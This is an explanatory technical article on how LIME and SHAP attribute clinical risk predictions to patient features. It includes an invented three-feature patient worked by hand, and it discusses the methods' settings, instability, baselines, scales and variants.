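# Explaining Clinical Machine-Learning Predictions with LIME and SHAP: What Clinicians Understand and How Standards Could Be Set

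## Clinical risk predictions and what an explanation is for

A clinical risk prediction estimates how likely a patient is to suffer an event such as death within 30 days or a serious infection after surgery. Doctors have long made such estimates with severity scores, which assign points for factors such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Over the past decade researchers have increasingly turned to machine learning, in which a program uses past cases to find how patients' records relate to their outcomes. Many of the resulting models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two methods for explaining such a model's prediction for a given patient. Both give each item of information about the patient a number for its contribution to the predicted risk.

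Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, distinguish risk prediction from diagnosis. In diagnosis the disease is usually already present and the model helps find it, while a risk prediction concerns the near or distant future. A scan or biopsy can often confirm or rule out a diagnosis soon afterwards. No bedside test can show whether 40% was the right risk for one patient, because 40% is compatible with the event either happening or not. A clinician who doubts the number can examine little except the model's track record and the reasons behind the number, which is much of the appeal of an explanation.

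### From a record to a risk

Developers begin with a table of past patients. Each row is a patient, each column is a feature (an input to the model, such as age, lactate or a past diagnosis), and a last column records whether the event happened. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies that predicted surgical outcomes from electronic health records, and 178 of them used tables of this kind. The most common preoperative features were demographic details, existing illnesses, medical history, laboratory results and details of the procedure. Records have gaps, and 93 of the studies filled them with estimates, most often simple ones such as the average or most common value among the other patients, so a model may receive a lactate value that was never measured.

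Training then adjusts the model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, the program finds one weight for each feature. To get a new patient's risk, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total, s, into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the patient's feature values, the b's are the weights, and b₀ is a constant. A positive weight means that higher values of the feature go with higher risk, and a negative weight means the reverse. A decision tree splits patients by a series of yes-or-no conditions (lactate above some level, age over 75) and assigns a risk to each final group. Both are interpretable models because they are simple enough that a person can read their structure as the explanation. This is true only while they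 stay small, since a regression with 300 weights is hard for anyone to follow. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives shallow trees and logistic regression with a limited number of features as examples of interpretable design.

Most developers use more complex models. A random forest, which appeared in 115 of the 190 surgical studies, builds many decision trees on different random samples of the patients and combines their predictions. Boosting, best known in the version called XGBoost (64 studies), builds trees one after another, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree, but not the combined result of several hundred. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks are the usual black-box models, meaning models whose path from inputs to output is too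 complex for a person to follow directly.

In return, these models can capture combinations, such as a high lactate that raises the risk more in a patient who is also breathing fast. Some evidence suggests that they predict better than the older scores. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) in intensive care, nine of which allowed 17 direct comparisons with a conventional severity score. The machine-learning models were ahead by a median of 0.108 on the usual measure, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. The size of this gain is uncertain, because the reviewers judged 45 of the 75 studies to be at high risk of bias. Whether such gains justify using a black box is a separate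 dispute.

Only 38 of the sepsis studies reported calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the event happens to about 40 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%. Explanations don't fill this gap, because a method such as SHAP divides the predicted risk among the model's inputs whether or not that risk is well calibrated.

### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for altered versions of one patient's data. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's prediction and an average prediction, and uses a rule from game theory to divide it among the features. Both can work without access to the model's internals, so a hospital could in principle apply them to software it had bought, as long as it could enter altered patient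 data and read the predicted risks.

A local explanation covers one patient's prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many patients, often as a ranked list of features. SHAP can supply both. It gives each feature's contribution to a patient's prediction, and an analyst can rank the features by averaging the absolute values of these contributions across patients. The ranking shows which features most influence the model's predictions overall, but not whether a feature raised or lowered a particular patient's predicted risk.

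An attribution is the signed number that LIME or SHAP gives a feature for its contribution to the prediction. In a SHAP example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. Age contributes +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medications −1, which together make up the 5-point difference.

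Padmanabhan and colleagues warn against reading "medications −1" as evidence that the drugs are protecting the patient, because attributions describe associations in the model, not causes in the body. They recall a well-known risk model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. Those patients had done better because they typically received more aggressive care, which the model could not take into account. A correct attribution for such a model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to base treatment on it.

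Researchers don't agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Padmanabhan and colleagues use "interpretability" for the model's overall logic and "explainability" for the rationale behind an individual prediction. Mesinovic and colleagues use "interpretability" for the link between a model's outputs and its input features, and "explainability" for a wider idea that also includes the user's experience, bias and fairness. A hospital that writes "the model must be explainable" into a contract could therefore receive several quite different products.

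### Five jobs for an explanation

People often want explanations for different purposes. In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (2024), Caterson, Lewin and Williamson list four general ones: to justify a model, control it, improve it and discover something new. Clinicians and hospitals have more specific purposes, and each requires different information.

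A ward doctor who receives an alert that a patient is likely to deteriorate may first want to check whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds. A local attribution helps with this only if the doctor can also see the feature values and where they came from. If most of the predicted risk comes from lactate, the doctor needs to know whether the lactate value was measured an hour ago, measured a day ago, or is an average filled in for a missing result.

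Choosing an action is harder because it requires an estimate of what would happen to the patient under different treatments, which an attribution doesn't provide. For example, age may contribute heavily to a predicted risk, but clinicians can't treat it. Yang and Liu suggest that simple feature lists might be enough for some yes-or-no tasks, while causal or counterfactual explanations might be more persuasive for treatment decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model's prediction to change, but Caterson and colleagues caution that what is true of the model may not hold for the patient. The two are often confused in practice. Most of the publications in their review emphasized causal reasoning when interpreting their models, especially those on COVID-19.

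Catching an error differs from checking a prediction because the doctor has to decide when to disregard the model, and needs other information to compare with its prediction. An attribution can expose an error in the features, such as a mistyped age or an implausible reason, but not one caused by a missing feature. If the model has no input for the operation the patient had this morning, the explanation will show no contribution for it and will look as complete as any other. The best-known success in catching an error comes from imaging rather than patient records. Researchers found that a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to particular hospitals.

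When a doctor justifies a decision to a patient, the explanation needs to be short, in ordinary words, and about the decision as well as the risk. Mesinovic and colleagues argue that clinicians need to be able to justify their decisions to both patients and colleagues, even where no law requires it. A chart showing how much each of 20 features raised or lowered the predicted risk is a poor basis for that explanation. The reasons for a referral will also include things that were not included in the model's data, such as the patient's wishes.

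An auditor instead examines the model across thousands of patients. Global explanations are useful for this, since an auditor who saw asthma listed as protective would know to investigate. But the auditor also needs error rates and calibration for each group of patients, which attributions don't provide. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that SHAP values are not suitable for comparing individual patients across subgroups.

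Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial by Mesinovic and Zhu that covers 97 studies, therefore separates evaluations by type, including agreement with medical knowledge, expert review, effect on decisions and fit with the clinical workflow.

### How common LIME and SHAP are

Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies, published up to June 2023, that used tables of patient records. SHAP appeared in 63 of them (83%) and LIME in 8. The review included only studies that applied a post hoc explanation method that works with any model, so the 83% is SHAP's share among studies using such methods, not among all clinical prediction studies.

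Reviews that start from all the prediction models in a field give a more mixed picture. These include the surgical and sepsis reviews, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, and a review of kidney disease models, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

| Review | Studies | Any explanation method | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, surgery | 190 | 56 | 26 | no count given |
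| Mazza and colleagues, sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 64 | most frequent, no count given | some, no count given |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 | 9 | 1 |
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 | 16 | 7 | 2 (both with SHAP) |

Different search dates probably explain part of the spread. The surgical search ended in June 2023 and the sepsis search in April 2026, and Caterson and colleagues describe a steep rise in use over the years they covered. The type of model must matter too. Boosted trees, which pair easily with SHAP, were the main model in 44 of the 75 sepsis studies, whereas the palliative care studies mostly relied on plain feature rankings. In every review that counted LIME, only a minority of studies used it.

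None of this shows that SHAP is the better method for clinicians. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the repeated use of SHAP and LIME to popularity rather than systematic comparison, and Caterson and colleagues found that authors seldom justified their choice. Most of these explanations are also not meant for bedside use. Only 30 of the 76 studies in the 2024 review presented SHAP values for individual patients. In the sepsis studies, the explanation was usually a global ranking, and few authors connected it to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or any other action by a clinician. A global ranking can help an auditor but is of little use to a ward doctor responding to an alert.

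### An invented patient

This example uses an invented model, patient and numbers, and is small enough for readers to work through an explanation by hand. The model predicts a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating from three features: high lactate (L), fast breathing (R) and age over 75 (A). The patient has all three, and the model predicts a risk of 40%.

To see what each feature contributes, an analyst needs the model's output when only some features are set to the patient's values. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst takes the other values from a reference group of patients. For row "L" in the table below, the analyst sets lactate to high, runs the model once with each reference patient's breathing and age, and averages the outputs.

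| Features that take the patient's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| L | 22% |
| R | 16% |
| A | 12% |
| L and R | 34% |
| L and A | 28% |
| R and A | 18% |
| L, R and A | 40% |

The first row is the baseline from which SHAP measures contributions. It is the average prediction over a reference group, which someone has to choose. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025), for instance, condensed its whole dataset into 100 representative data points to save computing time. Healthier or sicker patients would give a different baseline, and so a different gap between the baseline and the prediction to explain. The 22% in the second row is not the rate at which real patients with high lactate deteriorate, because the averaging ignores that such patients also tend to breathe fast.

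The patient's risk is 30 percentage points above the baseline. Separately, high lactate adds 12 points, fast breathing 6 and age 2, for a total of 20. The other 10 come from combinations. Lactate and breathing together add 24 points, 6 more than the sum of their separate effects, and lactate and age together add 18, which is 4 more. Breathing and age together add 8, the same as their separate effects. Fast breathing therefore adds 6 points on its own and 12 once the lactate is known to be high, but an attribution gives it only one number.

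## Computing a LIME explanation for one patient

LIME reduces the effect of a feature such as fast breathing to one number by fitting a simple model to altered versions of the patient's data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed that an explanation can rarely be faithful to a complex model everywhere without being as complex as the model itself, so they required only that it match the model's behaviour for cases close to the one being explained. A feature that matters a lot across all patients may therefore have little weight for this patient, or vice versa.

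### The algorithm

1. The program makes thousands of copies of the patient's record and changes some of the features in each copy.
2. It runs the black box on every altered copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the patient.
4. It fits a linear model (a constant plus one coefficient for each feature) to the recorded risks, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most. The model is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few features.
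5. It reports the coefficients as the explanation.

The running time depends on how many altered copies the program makes and how quickly the black-box model makes predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

They write the explanation as the solution to an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

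L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The patient's record |
| f | The black box; f(z) is its predicted risk for record z |
| z, z′ | An altered record, and its simplified form as a list of 1s (feature as in the patient) and 0s (feature changed) |
| g, G | A candidate simple model, and the family it comes from, here linear models |
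| D, σ | The distance between two records, and the width that determines how fast weights fall with distance |
| π_x(z) | The weight of altered record z |
| L | The total weighted error of g as an imitation of f |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for complexity |
| ξ(x) | The explanation: the g with the lowest sum of error and penalty |

In the 2016 paper, Ω is zero for a linear model with at most K features and infinite for any larger one, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the paper's method selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the model on those K features by weighted least squares.

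### Bins and default settings

Ribeiro and colleagues developed the method on text and images, where switching a feature off means deleting a word or greying out a patch, but a lactate result has no natural "off". The standard software therefore cuts each continuous feature into bins. According to the documentation of the LIME package for Python, the default is quartiles, so each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training patients. If the top quartile of lactate starts at 2.4 mmol/L, the explanation for a patient in that quartile will contain a line such as "lactate > 2.4" and its coefficient. An altered patient counts as unchanged on lactate if the new value is also above 2.4.

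*lime tabular*, a public copy of the package's source code, shows how the program builds an altered patient. For each feature separately it draws a bin, with the same frequencies as in the training data, and then picks a value inside the bin. The other defaults are these:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Altered patients | 5,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean |
| Kernel width (σ) | 0.75 × √(number of features) |
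| Features shown | At most 10 |
| Choice of features | Added one at a time if the limit is 6 or fewer; otherwise those with the largest weights in a fit on all features |
| Linear model | Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly |
| Random seed | Not fixed |

The package uses ridge regression where the paper used the lasso followed by least squares, and it takes the square root of the paper's weight. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the default version, gives the width as √(0.75 × number of features). For 30 features, that is 4.7 instead of the 4.1 in the documentation and code. The R version also draws 5,000 altered cases but measures distance with Gower's formula (tidymodels manual). Reporting only that LIME was used with default settings is therefore not enough for someone else to reproduce an explanation.

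The default neighbourhood is also less local than the method's name suggests. With 30 features and the width in the code, changing the bin of one feature lowers an altered patient's weight by only 3%. A typical altered patient falls in a different bin on about three-quarters of the features but still has a weight of about 0.5. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also notes that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood closer to global than local and leaves the weights to correct for this. The weights do little to correct it at the default width. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with a wide kernel, each coefficient becomes the average prediction for altered patients inside this patient's bin minus the average for those outside it.

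They still consider the default width satisfactory, because narrow widths cause worse problems. As the width shrinks, all the coefficients tend to zero, and some change sign before reaching it. In their experiment with a model trained on wine data, the same feature of the same case had a positive coefficient at some widths and a negative one at others. In a clinical chart, such a sign change would turn a reason for concern into a reason for reassurance without any change in the patient or the model.

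Because of binning, two patients who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This could happen to a patient with a lactate of 2.5 and one with a lactate of 9, even if the black box gives them very different risks. Patients with lactates of 2.3 and 2.5 may get quite different explanations because a bin boundary lies between them. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning also removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the slope of the model at the patient's actual values.

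Finer bins reduce the first problem but can create another. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the same prediction of a simple linear model twice, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five, the case fell into the middle bin on every feature, the bins above and below it cancelled each other out, and all the coefficients dropped to nearly zero, although the model used every feature.

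They found that for a linear black box, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. But they also found misleading artefacts when the black box divides patients into groups by cut-offs, as the trees in random forests and boosted models do.

### The invented patient

The table of eight risks is small enough to fit by hand. Each row stands for one kind of altered patient. Suppose a row's weight halves for each feature switched off. The full patient (40% risk) then has weight 1, each of the three rows with two features has weight 1/2, each of the three with one feature has 1/4, and the empty row has 1/8.

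Because every switched-off feature cuts the weight by the same factor, the least-squares coefficient for lactate is just the weighted average risk of the rows with high lactate minus that of the rows without it:

With L: (1 × 40 + ½ × 34 + ½ × 28 + ¼ × 22) / 2.25 = 34.0

Without L: (½ × 18 + ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 12 + ⅛ × 10) / 1.125 = 15.3

The difference is 18.7 percentage points. The same calculation gives 10.0 for fast breathing and 4.7 for age, and the fitted constant is 5.6. The 10.0 for breathing is a weighted average of its two effects in the table, 12 points with high lactate and 6 without. The 12 counts twice as much because the rows with high lactate have twice the total weight.

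For this patient, the linear model predicts 38.9%, while the black box predicts 40%. The three coefficients add up to 33.3 points, although the patient's risk is 30 points above the 10% baseline. Both mismatches arise because least squares fits all eight rows as closely as it can overall and doesn't have to match any of them exactly. It is therefore a mistake to read LIME's bars as a breakdown of the 40%. SHAP's contributions, by contrast, add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline by construction.

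The choice of neighbourhood changes the numbers too:

| Each feature switched off multiplies the weight by | Lactate | Breathing | Age | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all rows count equally) | 17.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 37.5% |
| ½ | 18.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 38.9% |
| ¼ | 20.0 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 39.6% |
| nearly 0 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 40.0% |

All four rows of this table are correct LIME-style explanations of the same prediction. The coefficients grow as the neighbourhood narrows because each feature adds more risk when the others are present, and a narrow neighbourhood consists mostly of cases where they are. The order of the features stays the same here, but it could change in a model with stronger interactions between features.

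The software returns two figures for judging the fit: the linear model's prediction for the patient, and R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces. With the weight halving each time, R² on the eight rows is 0.98. A low value would mean that the black box is too curved near this patient for any linear summary. A high value doesn't guarantee a good fit close to the patient, because R² is measured over the whole chosen neighbourhood, which may be very wide. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind.

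### Why two runs can disagree

An analyst can work through every combination of three yes-or-no features, but thirty features with four bins each have about a billion billion combinations. LIME samples 5,000 of these at random. Each run draws a new sample and fits a slightly different model. Small shifts in the coefficients can swap the ranks of two features with similar coefficients, and a feature ranked near tenth may drop off the chart, which shows at most ten. A doctor who reopened an explanation could therefore find different reasons for the same prediction, even though the patient's record had not changed.

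Measurements on medical data give reason to doubt the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because distant cases get less weight. In *DLIME* (2019), which proposes an alternative without random sampling, the researchers generated explanations ten times and compared the sets of features using the Jaccard distance. This is the share of the features across two explanations that appear in only one of them, so 0% means identical sets and 100% means no overlap.

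| Data | LIME on a random forest | LIME on a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Liver disease | 17.9% | 55.0% |
| Hepatitis | 16.5% | 39.0% |

If each explanation listed ten features, a distance of 58% would mean that two runs shared about six of them, and a distance of 9% would mean that they shared nine or ten. These figures are weak evidence of how unstable LIME would be on a given hospital's model, because they come from a paper that promotes a competing method and the data concern diagnosis rather than future risk. But they show that the instability can be large and depends heavily on the black-box model.

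The Jaccard measure also ignores order. Two explanations that list the same ten features in a different order have a distance of zero, although a busy reader may look only at the top two. *S-LIME* (2021) therefore compares the top feature, the top two, and so on up to the top five over 20 repetitions. It uses a random forest of 500 trees and a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. Its stabilized version of LIME gave more consistent explanations than the original.

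There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- **More altered patients.** Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they advise taking as many as possible. Random error shrinks slowly, however. Halving it takes about four times as many samples, or 20,000 model runs instead of 5,000. *S-LIME* automates the choice by adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selected features would hold up in a new draw. When two features are almost equally important, that can take a very large number.
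- **Repeated runs.** Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times and plotted the spread of each coefficient. This is the most informative option, because it shows which parts of the explanation are solid. At three seconds a run it would take five minutes per patient, and clinicians would have to read ranges instead of single bars.
- **A fixed random seed.** The package lets users fix the seed, so that the same input always produces the same output. This costs nothing and helps with record-keeping, but it only hides the uncertainty. Another seed would still have given another answer.
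- **Deterministic variants.** *DLIME* replaces the random copies with a cluster of similar patients from the training data, and its Jaccard distance was zero in all six comparisons. It needs access to those patients' records, which a hospital that bought its software may not have, and an unusual patient may have few close matches. Its explanations can also differ from LIME's. Perfect repeatability is no evidence that they describe the model any better.

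None of these options removes the dependence on bins and kernel width. With unlimited samples, LIME would give the same answer every time for the same bins and kernel width, but changing either could still change the answer.

### Altered patients who could not exist

The program draws each feature separately, so the altered cases don't preserve even strong correlations in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. Some of the 5,000 may have a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic, or a body weight from the lowest quartile with a body mass index from the highest. The black box returns a risk for each of them, although it was never trained on such patients and its output may be close to arbitrary. The linear model then treats these outputs like any others, because the weights depend on how many bins an altered patient shares with the real one, not on whether such a patient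 is possible. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it adds impossible patients at the same rate. *DLIME* avoids the problem by using real neighbours, but it has the drawbacks already described.

Correlated features also make a single coefficient harder to interpret. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who had not. They used ten features of 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were about equally accurate. They then ran LIME on each model for the same participant. Alcohol consumption pointed towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two, while body mass index pointed towards it in only one.

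The four models may really have used alcohol in different ways, so this doesn't prove that LIME was wrong. When features overlap as much as these did, models can reach similar accuracy while relying on each feature to a different degree. Salih and colleagues add that a linear coefficient normally describes a change in one feature while the others stay the same, which is unrealistic when features tend to change together. When a patient's body mass index falls, their cholesterol and blood pressure often change too, but LIME's coefficient for body mass index leaves those changes out.

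## Computing SHAP values for one patient

SHAP also gives each feature a single number, but it averages the feature's effects by a fixed rule, so nobody has to choose a kernel width. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a prediction, the players are the features and the winnings are the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Other researchers had already applied the rule to predictions when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and showed how the rule relates to LIME.

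### Averaging over every order

Suppose an analyst reveals the invented patient's features one at a time, starting from the 10% baseline. If lactate comes first, the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 22%, so lactate adds 12 percentage points. If it comes last, the risk rises from 18% to 40%, so it adds 22 points. No order is more correct than another, so SHAP averages lactate's contribution over all six possible orders.

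| Order | Lactate (L) | Breathing (R) | Age (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, A | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| L, A, R | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| R, L, A | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| R, A, L | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| A, L, R | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| A, R, L | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average** | **17** | **9** | **4** |

The three averages add up to the 30 points between the baseline and the prediction. For any number of features, the contribution of feature i is:

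φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. M is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S take the patient's values, so the table of eight risks lists v(S) for every possible set. The second bracket is the number of points that feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain. For lactate, the formula gives:

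(1/3 × 12) + (1/6 × 18) + (1/6 × 16) + (1/3 × 22) = 17

In this example, a simpler calculation also gives lactate's 17 points. Lactate adds 12 points on its own. It also gets half of the 6 extra points that arise when high lactate and fast breathing occur together, and half of the 4 extra points for lactate and age, so its total is 12 + 3 + 2 = 17. Breathing gets 6 + 3 = 9, and age gets 2 + 2 = 4.

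A chart of the three totals doesn't show how much of each comes from the feature alone and how much from its joint effects with other features. To separate these, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, propose SHAP interaction values, which here report the separate effects (12, 6 and 2) and the joint effects (6 and 4). A doctor could then see that fast breathing raises the predicted risk more because the lactate is high. The explanation can get long, because 30 features form 435 pairs.

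### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once.

| Axiom | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The contributions add up to the gap between prediction and baseline | Whether the prediction is right, and whether the baseline suits this patient |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every combination get equal contributions | Whether the two matter equally in the body |
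| Dummy | A feature that never changes the average prediction gets zero | Whether a feature with a contribution of zero is unimportant |
| Additivity | If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs | Anything a clinician would ask about |

Efficiency is a weak condition by itself, because a method that gave all 30 points to lactate would also satisfy it. A clinician who confirms that the bars add up learns nothing about the quality of the model.

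*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes symmetry as equal credit for features that are equally informative about the model's prediction. A low blood pressure and the drug a doctor started to treat it could therefore get bars of the same length, even though one led to the other.

Under the dummy axiom, a feature the model does not use gets a SHAP value of zero. A feature the model relies on heavily can also get zero, so a zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient whose lactate is exactly average therefore gets zero for lactate, however large the weight. In more complex models, a feature can also get zero because it raises the predicted risk in some combinations of features and lowers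 it in others.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees for the risk of a disease. In the first tree, the risk score is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second tree is the same except that a cough adds 10. An older method, which follows only the order of the tree's splits, gives cough a smaller contribution in the second tree, although cough matters more there. SHAP raises cough's contribution from 30 to 35.

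Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise in the first tree between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This is modest support for the rule, since a two-feature tree is much simpler than a clinical model and the participants were not chosen for expertise.

### The reference group

The axioms don't determine which patients the baseline should come from. Suppose everyone in the reference group is over 75 and the group is otherwise the same. An absent age now always takes the value "over 75", so age adds nothing in any order, and the baseline becomes the 12% from the row for age alone. The average risk is 28% with high lactate added, 18% with fast breathing added, and 40% with both. Lactate adds 16 points when it is added before fast breathing and 22 when it is added after, which averages to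 19.

| Reference group | Baseline | Lactate | Breathing | Age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 17 | 9 | 4 | 40% |
| All over 75 | 12% | 19 | 9 | 0 | 40% |

Both explanations are correct, and they describe the same patient and model. The first compares the patient with a group of mixed ages, and the second with other people over 75. A doctor who didn't know about the second reference group might wrongly conclude that the model ignores age. Lactate's share rises in the second explanation because high lactate adds more risk in older patients.

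Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence on the baseline counts as a failure only if researchers don't report which baseline they chose, or present the result as the only possible one. This seems fair to the method. But a doctor usually sees the chart without the methods section, so the baseline has to appear on the chart.

### The scale

SHAP can divide a probability or its log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) and correspond to the total s in logistic regression. On the log-odds scale, 10% is −2.20 and 40% is −0.41, so the gap is 1.79 instead of 30 points. If the analyst converts all eight risks and repeats the calculation, lactate gets 1.02, breathing 0.54 and age 0.23. (Software would average the log-odds over the reference patients, which usually gives a somewhat different baseline.)

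The bars keep nearly the same proportions for this patient, but they become much harder to read because a log-odds contribution has no fixed value in percentage points. A contribution of 1.02 would take a patient from 10% to about 24%, or from 40% to about 65%. Converting the three bars separately, each from the 10% baseline, gives a total of only about 22 points.

The scale of SHAP values often depends on the type of model. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes normally add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, while random forests average probabilities. A hospital that replaced one with the other could get charts that look the same but have different units.

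Percentages can also be misread. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a random forest's prediction for one patient in a heart disease dataset. The contributions sum to −0.1915, including −0.15 for the type of chest pain and +0.14 for the slope of one segment of the heart tracing. They describe this as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. The two figures are consistent if the baseline was about 53%, because a drop of 19 percentage points from 53% is a relative drop of 36%. A reader who took the 36% for percentage points would think the difference was nearly twice as large as it is.

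### Filling in absent features

There are also two ways to choose the values that stand in for absent features. The interventional version takes them from the reference group regardless of the patient's known features, while the conditional version takes them only from patients who share those features. If lactate is known to be high, the conditional version would fill in breathing rate from patients with high lactate, who tend to breathe fast. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but then offer the option of assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

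A duplicate feature shows the difference. Suppose the patient's record holds the same lactate result in two columns, one in mmol/L and one in mg/dL, and the model uses only the first. Suppose also that lactate, breathing and age are unrelated in the reference group, so the eight risks do not change.

| Version | Lactate, mmol/L (used) | Lactate, mg/dL (ignored) | Breathing | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
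| Interventional | 17 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Conditional | 7.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

In the conditional version, knowing one lactate column means knowing the other, so each gets credit only in the orders where it comes before the other. Breathing gains a point because it adds 12 points instead of 6 once lactate is known, and having two lactate columns makes it more likely that at least one comes before breathing.

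An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's postcode would choose the interventional version, which gives credit only to features the model uses (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). The conditional version could give the postcode a bar just because it correlates with income or illness. But if a retrained model happened to use the mg/dL column, the interventional chart would move all 17 points there even though nothing of medical interest had changed, while the conditional chart would stay the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the interventional version true to the model and the conditional one true to the data, and argues that neither is right in general.

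Each version also has a practical weakness. The interventional version runs the model on some of the same impossible patients as LIME. The conditional version needs enough similar patients to average over, and with many features there may be almost none. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions.

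Many real clinical features overlap, though few duplicate each other exactly. SHAP's global rankings of the ten features differed across the four heart-attack models built by Salih and colleagues. Body mass index came third in one, seventh in another and last in the other two. Overlap between the features probably explains part of the difference, as with LIME's coefficients for these models.

### Eight versions under one name

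Analysts can fill in absent features in more than two ways. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods that all use the same Shapley formula. Their data came mostly from finance, but one of the five datasets concerned risk in pregnancy.

| Version | Values given to absent features | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, zero | Zero | Can be impossible, such as a blood pressure of 0 |
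| Fixed baseline, mean | The average of each feature | May describe nobody |
| Uniform | Any value within set limits, all equally likely | Ignores how common each value is |
| Marginal | Values drawn together from the reference data | Breaks the link with the patient's known features |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | Breaks all links between features |
| Conditional | Values from cases that resemble the patient on the known features | Hard to estimate with many features |
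| Search counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a chosen prediction | Unstable and slow to compute |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range | Sensitive to small changes in the patient's data |

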